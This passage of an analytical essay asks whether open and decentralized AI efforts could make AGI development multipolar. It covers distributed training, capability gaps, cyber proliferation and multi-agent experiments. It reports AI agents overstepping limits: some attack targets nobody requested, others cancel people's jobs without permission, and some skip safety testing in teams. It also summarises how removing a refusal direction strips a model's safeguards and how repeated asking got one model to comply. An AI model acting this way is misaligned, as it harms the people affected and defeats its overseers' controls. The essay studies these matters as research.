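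The scheme also makes a model less open than gpt-oss, which anyone can run without reporting anything. Sentient objects to gatekeepers, but a platform that must approve each use is one, so Sentient would have to share control of the platform. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) extends the idea to models that a community owns, but someone must decide who belongs to the community. If token holders decide, large investors and low turnout could cause the same problems as at SingularityNET.

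In June 2026 the Sentient Foundation committed $42 million to open-source AGI through grants and investments in start-ups (Turner, 2026, *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders*). The Chinese version of the announcement, *Sentient基金会承诺投入4200万美元，推进开源通用人工智能发展* (2026), adds that the grants require no equity and that the partners include Alibaba Cloud, the investment firm Franklin Templeton and Princeton University. Sachi Kamiya, who runs the foundation's investments, accused a few companies of trying to become an OPEC for intelligence, able to set its price and decide who gets it.

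The conditions are loose for a programme about openness. An applicant needs only one important open component that contributes substantially to the project's value and adoption. A start-up could therefore publish a popular search tool and keep the model behind it secret. Allowing this may be a sensible way to help businesses survive, but outsiders could not do what Hibbard wanted and check the model for flaws.

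### How distant computers train one model

Groups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis want people to pool their computers and train models together. Nous mainly argues for openness, while Pluralis puts more weight on collective ownership. Nous's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* pointed to the growing stock of data-centre computers that large companies leave idle as they install newer ones.

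The main obstacle is the internet's speed. In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups exchange corrections to the weights after every batch. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the independent research group Epoch AI, calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter V3 this way over home connections would take 5,000 years, with each exchange taking about eight days.

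A method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, makes the exchanges less frequent. Suppose one of the model's weights is 2.00, and computers in London and Osaka each hold a copy. Each trains alone for 100 steps on its own text, after which London's copy is 2.06 and Osaka's is 2.02. The computers then exchange and average their changes, and both restart from 2.04, having communicated once instead of 100 times. In the original experiments, computers could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in quality.

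Training becomes less efficient as the number of computers grows, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one computer to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. By its rough extrapolation, 10,000 computers would need six times as much computation as a data centre to get the same result.

Covenant AI combined infrequent exchanges with heavy compression. Each participant in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) trained for about 20 minutes and then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to the model's weights, rounded to a few possible values. Participants saved what they left out and added it to later rounds. The compression made the messages more than 146 times smaller, and each exchange took about 70 seconds.

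Anyone with the hardware could join, so Covenant also had to detect cheating. A validator checked whether each participant's changes made the model better at predicting a sample of text. If the changes helped more with random text than with the text assigned to that participant, the participant had probably copied someone else's work, and the validator gave them a negative score. This score is a firmer basis for payment than a customer's opinion of a translation. But a change can improve the model's predictions and still introduce a hidden fault, so the score is better evidence of a participant's contribution than of the model's safety.

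The hardware requirement also excluded most people. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, divides the model itself among the participants, so each holds only a few of its layers and needs only one chip. Text passes through the layers from one computer to the next, so the computers must communicate constantly. The system therefore compresses those messages as well.

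Pluralis used the same general approach with home computers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model in 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the run was still 63% as efficient as a data centre.

Agora's design prevents any single participant from holding all the weights, so that the people who trained a model can share the income from it. This shares control without opening the weights, but it gives up the outside inspection that Goertzel and Pitt hoped for. Pluralis also kept a central role in this run, since its services admitted participants and saved copies of the model during training.

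### How large the runs are

Researchers often estimate the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Tokens here are word fragments and are unrelated to TAO. For Covenant-72B, this gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 5 × 10²³ operations. The table applies the same estimate to the other runs.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Word fragments | Operations | Who took part |
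|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200s |
| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 rented chips in five US data centres |
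| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis) | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | Anyone, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

Parameter counts alone are misleading here. Orion has the most parameters, but Macrocosmos stopped training after two days to save money, when the model had been trained on only a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. The run was a test of the system and didn't produce a useful model.

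Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these models. At least 70 participants contributed, with about 17 taking part in a typical round. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.1%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and the version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give. Covenant-72B also scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B, which got 65.6% and was trained on nearly twice as much text, but Llama 2 had come out in 2023, almost three years earlier.

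The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 1,000 times as many as Covenant-72B. The true gap in late 2026 is probably wider, because leading companies seldom publish such figures and Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models grows fivefold each year.

Decentralized runs had been growing even faster, about twentyfold a year since 2020. If both trends had continued from December 2025, decentralized training would have caught up in five and a half years. But Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computation as Consilience, and the two later runs in the table were smaller. A much larger run may follow, as BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the subnet that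 Covenant left.

Other networks have pooled far more computers. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model like GPT-4 in about 100 days. Bitcoin has attracted roughly $30 billion of equipment, and an AI network with that much money could train a frontier model. Epoch AI concludes that training at that scale over the internet is probably feasible, but that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

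A single donor can do more for open AI than all of these volunteers have done. In August 2026 the Marin project, which began at Stanford, started training a 535-billion-parameter model while publishing its code, data and failures as it went. Marin's development is very open, but it depends on donated computing power, which Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits to a foundation set up by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. The plan was to use 11 racks of Nvidia machines for about three months and perform 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). That is more than five times as many as Covenant-72B took.

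At the rental price Cruz gives, Sentient's whole $42 million would pay for about four runs of Marin's size, or roughly a fiftieth of Grok 4's training. The foundation plans to divide the money among many projects, so none of them will train a near-frontier model from scratch.

### Could any of them make AGI development multipolar?

None of them can yet. Covenant-72B is the best evidence that they might, because its participants trained it from scratch, without a large company's weights. They still relied on Nvidia's chips, Cloudflare's storage and Google's program for dividing text into fragments, but no company could have stopped the run by ceasing to publish its models.

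Other projects depend on large companies more directly. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 computers to improve the reasoning of QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had already trained and released. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3, the successor to INTELLECT-2, in a centralized setting. Sentient's announcement cites DeepSeek as proof that open AI can succeed, and Kamiya expects open models to catch up with the frontier. If companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped releasing weights, developers who build on their models would have to keep using old versions or switch to much weaker ones.

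Pooling computers also produces one model at a time, so every copy of Covenant-72B has the same flaws. For AIs to keep one another in check, several networks would have to train different models. Each network would then have fewer computers, which would make it harder to catch up with the frontier.

The techniques don't favour small groups either. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large companies can use them to link their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, which would need far more power than any volunteer network has. Better methods for long-distance training could therefore help the leading companies stay ahead.

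The documents show little sign that these ventures took their ideas from Goertzel or OpenAI. Bittensor's white paper compares the network with Bitcoin, and Sentient cites Linux. Goertzel and Pitt also drew on Bitcoin and open-source software in 2012, but both were so well known that anyone might have chosen them. *Covenant-72B*'s reference list is technical and includes nothing by Goertzel.

If training over the internet reached the frontier, governments could no longer rely on finding secret projects by looking for large computers, as Hibbard hoped they could and as many current proposals for regulating AI assume they can. Covenant's run was easy to notice because the project advertised for participants and recorded their work on a public blockchain, but a private group could use the same methods on rented machines in many countries without telling anyone.

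## How the cases compare, and which predictions can now be checked

The table sets out what each venture opened, what it hoped for, and what it did when openness began to cost it something.

| Case | What it opened | How many AIs it expected | Who was to hold control | What it feared most | What it did when openness became costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCog (2008) | Code and participation | A community of AGIs with similar ethics | Everyone who took part | A small elite or a careless developer building AGI first | Kept the code open and managed with little money |
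| OpenAI (2015) | Papers and some code | Many, of similar power | People in general, with OpenAI's leaders settling hard cases | Google owning the one dominant AI | Sold access to its best models and stopped explaining how it built them |
| SingularityNET (2017) | Code, and a marketplace anyone could join | Many programs that might grow into one mind | Token holders, eventually | A company or an army owning AGI | Kept the code open but left final decisions to its Foundation |
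| Bittensor | Paid AI work that anyone could do | No particular number | Token holders | Companies or governments with the biggest computers | Left network upgrades to three people |
| Sentient | Model weights, under a licence | No particular number | A model's owners, who might be a community | A single entity controlling AGI | Designed a licence that makes companies report every use |
| Pluralis | Participation in training | One shared model at a time | The people who trained it | A few companies owning the best AI | Split up the weights so that no participant holds them all |

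Openness lasted best where the developers had the least to lose from it. OpenCog never had a system that a rival or a criminal had much reason to want, so Goertzel never faced the choice that OpenAI faced with GPT-3. We can't tell from OpenCog's history whether he would have kept a model like that open. The groups that wanted income from an expensive model each closed the part they needed to sell.

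Control also tended to end up with a few people, even where the code was public. SingularityNET's Foundation and Bittensor's three upgrade managers held powers that the founders had meant to spread widely. Anyone can copy a network's code, but most users will stay with the version that those few people approve.

Most of the founders worried more about who would own AI than about how it would behave. Goertzel and Pitt were unusual in asking how AGIs might keep one another honest. The only clear documented influence is between OpenCog and SingularityNET, through Goertzel. The other ventures could have drawn on open-source software, Bitcoin and a common distrust of large companies.

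### Takeoff has been gradual so far

Goertzel and Hibbard expected AI to improve over years, with warnings along the way. Alexander feared that an AI might go from cow-level to superhuman intelligence in a month. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. The first version of GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and three years later several companies had models above 155.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score | Weights |
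|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 159.4 | Closed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | February 2026 | 156.6 | Closed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | April 2026 | 156.2 | Closed |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 155.1 | Closed |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 151.6 | Open |

The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the top four is uncertain.

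Progress did come in bursts. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129, and o3, which OpenAI released the following April, scored 147. That jump didn't leave other developers behind. Anthropic already had a model at 142 in February 2025, DeepSeek reached the same level in May, and Google had a model at 147 in June.

The scores also fit Hibbard's forecast better than Altman's hope. Hibbard expected expensive hardware to leave a few large AIs in charge, while Altman hoped for AIs of similar power in very many hands. Several developers have kept their scores close, but they are mostly large companies.

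These scores stop in May 2026. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. Yudkowsky described this feedback in 2008. If it continues, a three-month lead could matter as much as a two-year lead once did.

Strong evidence shows that Goertzel and Hibbard were right about how AI would develop up to now. It is much weaker evidence about what will happen once AI does most AI research, which is when Yudkowsky expected progress to accelerate sharply.

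### How quickly dangerous abilities spread

Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have done this for hacking ability.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from some that suit a data analyst to others that need ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

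GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the network it got about as far as a closed model that was nearly seven months older. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2 separately and got similar results.

| Who measured it | Ability | Open models tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Up to October 2025 | 3 months |
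| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The trend isn't clear. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed since 2025, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general gap had widened slightly.

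When the best models are improving quickly, an open model can also be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. In December, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that a newer open model had matched an American one within 93 days but trailed the leaders by 11 to 12 points on the index. The difference can be larger in hacking. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

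Attackers don't need the best model, though. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers were running software made for testing a company's defences on "cheap, capable open models" or on models accessed through illegal resellers. The most common tool was Artex. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it, and someone had reportedly used it to break into the European Commission's systems in October.

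The NCSC's account doesn't separate attacks with open models from attacks with resold access to other companies' models, so it doesn't show how much open weights contributed. The NCSC also found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited, and thought ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough.

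Open models make some attacks very cheap. In AISI's tests, a full-length run against the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the companies' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got it to comply by asking again a few times.

Goertzel and Pitt observed in 2012 that malicious groups seldom manage to turn published science into working technology. That protection is weakening in computer security because AI models can do much of the technical work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used public security fixes that hadn't yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. The published fixes showed attackers where the bugs were, a risk that Linus's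 law doesn't account for.

Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. David Chismon, a co-author of the NCSC's post, also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

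The evidence on proliferation moderately favours the critics of openness. Dangerous abilities reach the public within months and criminals use them, as Alexander and Krakovna feared. But the attacks so far exploit familiar weaknesses, and no open model has caused anything like the catastrophe in Alexander's parable. AISI's results also suggest that the lead of closed models over open ones can give defenders several months to prepare, a benefit the early debate largely missed.

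### Short leads and the difficulty of pausing

Bostrom predicted in 2016 that openness about science and code would shrink leads until careful developers couldn't stop without being overtaken. Leads are short, but openness can't be the only reason, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and were still within a few points of one another in 2026.

Open weights put a different kind of pressure on the leaders, because a leader that pauses can now lose customers to models that cost less and that no company can withdraw. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that no one used R1, DeepSeek's January 2025 reasoning model, for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because these models can do many of the programming and agent tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

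Publishing a model's weights can also help a company compete, so a company may do it without believing in a multipolar world. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run out of computing power. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that releasing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines, which would spread it further than Moonshot could alone. Bostrom described a similar motive in 2016, when he noted that a software firm may give its product away to sell support for it.

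If Anthropic paused for six months, the time the careful team in Bostrom's argument needed to build its controls, and everyone else carried on at the same pace, it would lose its lead. Open models that had been four months behind would overtake it two months before it resumed, and its closest rivals would overtake it sooner.

People inside the companies describe the same problem. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together.

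Two months later, Amodei proposed a three-step plan to slow progress without halting it. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depend on rivals or governments, and Amodei wrote that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult for companies.

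Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Goertzel's view in 2010 that people should build early systems and learn from them, although Goertzel now rejects Amodei's motives.

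The plan met opposition almost at once. Altman and Musk backed it, but Goertzel reported that the White House pushed back and that Beijing denounced it as fearmongering. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Hibbard had asked the same question about Dr. Good, and Amodei's outside evaluators are only a partial answer as long as the company chooses them.

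Bostrom was therefore right that close competition makes it hard for developers to stop, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. The evidence that openness caused the competition is much weaker. Open weights add to the pressure, but the leading companies would probably be racing without them.

### Whether AIs correct one another

Both the 2012 and the 2015 arguments relied on many AIs restraining one that goes wrong, which works best if the AIs make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An AI from another company is therefore less likely to catch a model's mistake than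 it would be if their errors were independent.

Copies of one model can also fail together when each makes a reasonable choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide themselves between services that could together complete eight requests. The agents saw the same record of past successes, chose alike and left capacity unused. All five models tested did this. Giving the agents different random numbers reduced the waste in two of the models, while giving them all the same number worked less well.

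*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports the same result in a traffic simulation in which travellers received a shared warning. Of 240 human participants, 129 had an average journey of less than an hour, but none of the AI agents did. The agents had all avoided the same road. People spread out better, perhaps because their habits varied more. These two experiments support Bostrom's warning that AIs of one design can share a flaw, and show that the flaw needn't be visible in any single AI.

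A group might still correct its mistakes by checking its work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

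With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. So a model's behaviour on its own, or in one team, is a poor guide to how it will behave in another team.

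Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients, or fix it if they noticed. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task.

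The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, let it change any agent's work, and give the team a written statement of what safety required. This result is awkward for advocates of distributed control. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system.

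OpenAI's founders instead imagined a world in which each person has an AI that works for them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a small version of this in 77 scenarios. In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The researchers achieved 30% of the best possible result when each had their own Claude Opus 5 agent, and 64% when a single Opus 5 agent served everyone.

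Larger groups did worse partly because many agents never acted. Among teams running on GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models also cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission for their own benefit, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per trial, while agents running on Opus 5 never did.

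Rules made a large difference here too. In a simulated clinic, where each patient's agent tried to get an urgent appointment, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 70.5% of the time and a single agent 84.3%. With firmer instructions about booking and acting on what they heard, the teams succeeded 95.3% of the time. Many agents can therefore do better than one, but somebody has to write good rules for them. This fits Omohundro's view that a peaceful society of machines needs rules.

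None of these experiments included an AI that was trying to do harm, so they test the idea of mutual restraint only indirectly. The attack on Hugging Face is a more direct test. Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, with some agents sacrificing themselves for the group. So the attackers didn't restrain one another. But Hugging Face defended itself with an AI from a different developer, which is a small success for Altman's idea that good people's AIs would help contain a bad one.

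Overall, the evidence moderately favours Bostrom. AIs don't safeguard against one another just because there are many of them, and copies of one model are particularly poor at it. The evidence doesn't refute Goertzel and Pitt's version of the idea, because they wanted AGIs that could inspect one another's minds, and no one has built any.

### What outsiders have done with open weights

Goertzel, Pitt and Hibbard hoped that outsiders would examine open AI systems and find their flaws. Some research requires the weights. AISI, for example, says its Model Transparency team needs them for part of its work. The Middlebury researchers who trained GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda also needed a copy they could change.

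A clearer example is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open models already trained to refuse harmful requests. They compared the long lists of numbers that a model uses to represent harmful and harmless requests, and found a single pattern that largely controlled refusal. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed the pattern, and refused harmless ones when they added it. Outsiders couldn't have done this with a closed model, because they can't see or change its internal numbers.

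This was the sort of discovery Hibbard had hoped for, since it showed that safety training could be shallow and gave other researchers something specific to improve. It also gave everyone a cheap way to strip a model's safeguards. When programmers find a bug in Linux, they can publish a repair for users to install. A model's developer can train the next model differently but can't make people replace the copies they already have, and someone who wants the safeguards gone has no reason to accept a repair.

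Weights are also harder to examine than code. A programmer can often read a line of code and see what it is for, but a single weight means nothing on its own, and the developer may not have published the training data that would help explain it. Linus's law therefore applies less well to open-weight models than to the readable systems that Goertzel and Pitt partly had in mind.

Outsiders can learn a lot from closed models as well. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Anthropic's models, and they didn't need to look inside them because they were studying what the agents did. AISI and CAISI used the same tests to compare open and closed models.

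Amodei's evaluators would see what weights don't show, including how a company trains its models and whether it follows its own safety rules. Bostrom had recommended something similar in 2016. Giving evaluators this access could help safety without giving anything to criminals or rivals. However, a company could end the access unless the law required it, while nobody can take back published weights.

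Advocates of openness were right that outside scrutiny finds real flaws and that some of this work needs open weights. There is good evidence that openness helps research, but only weak evidence for their larger claim that scrutiny makes the open models themselves safer, because people can keep using old copies after a flaw is published.
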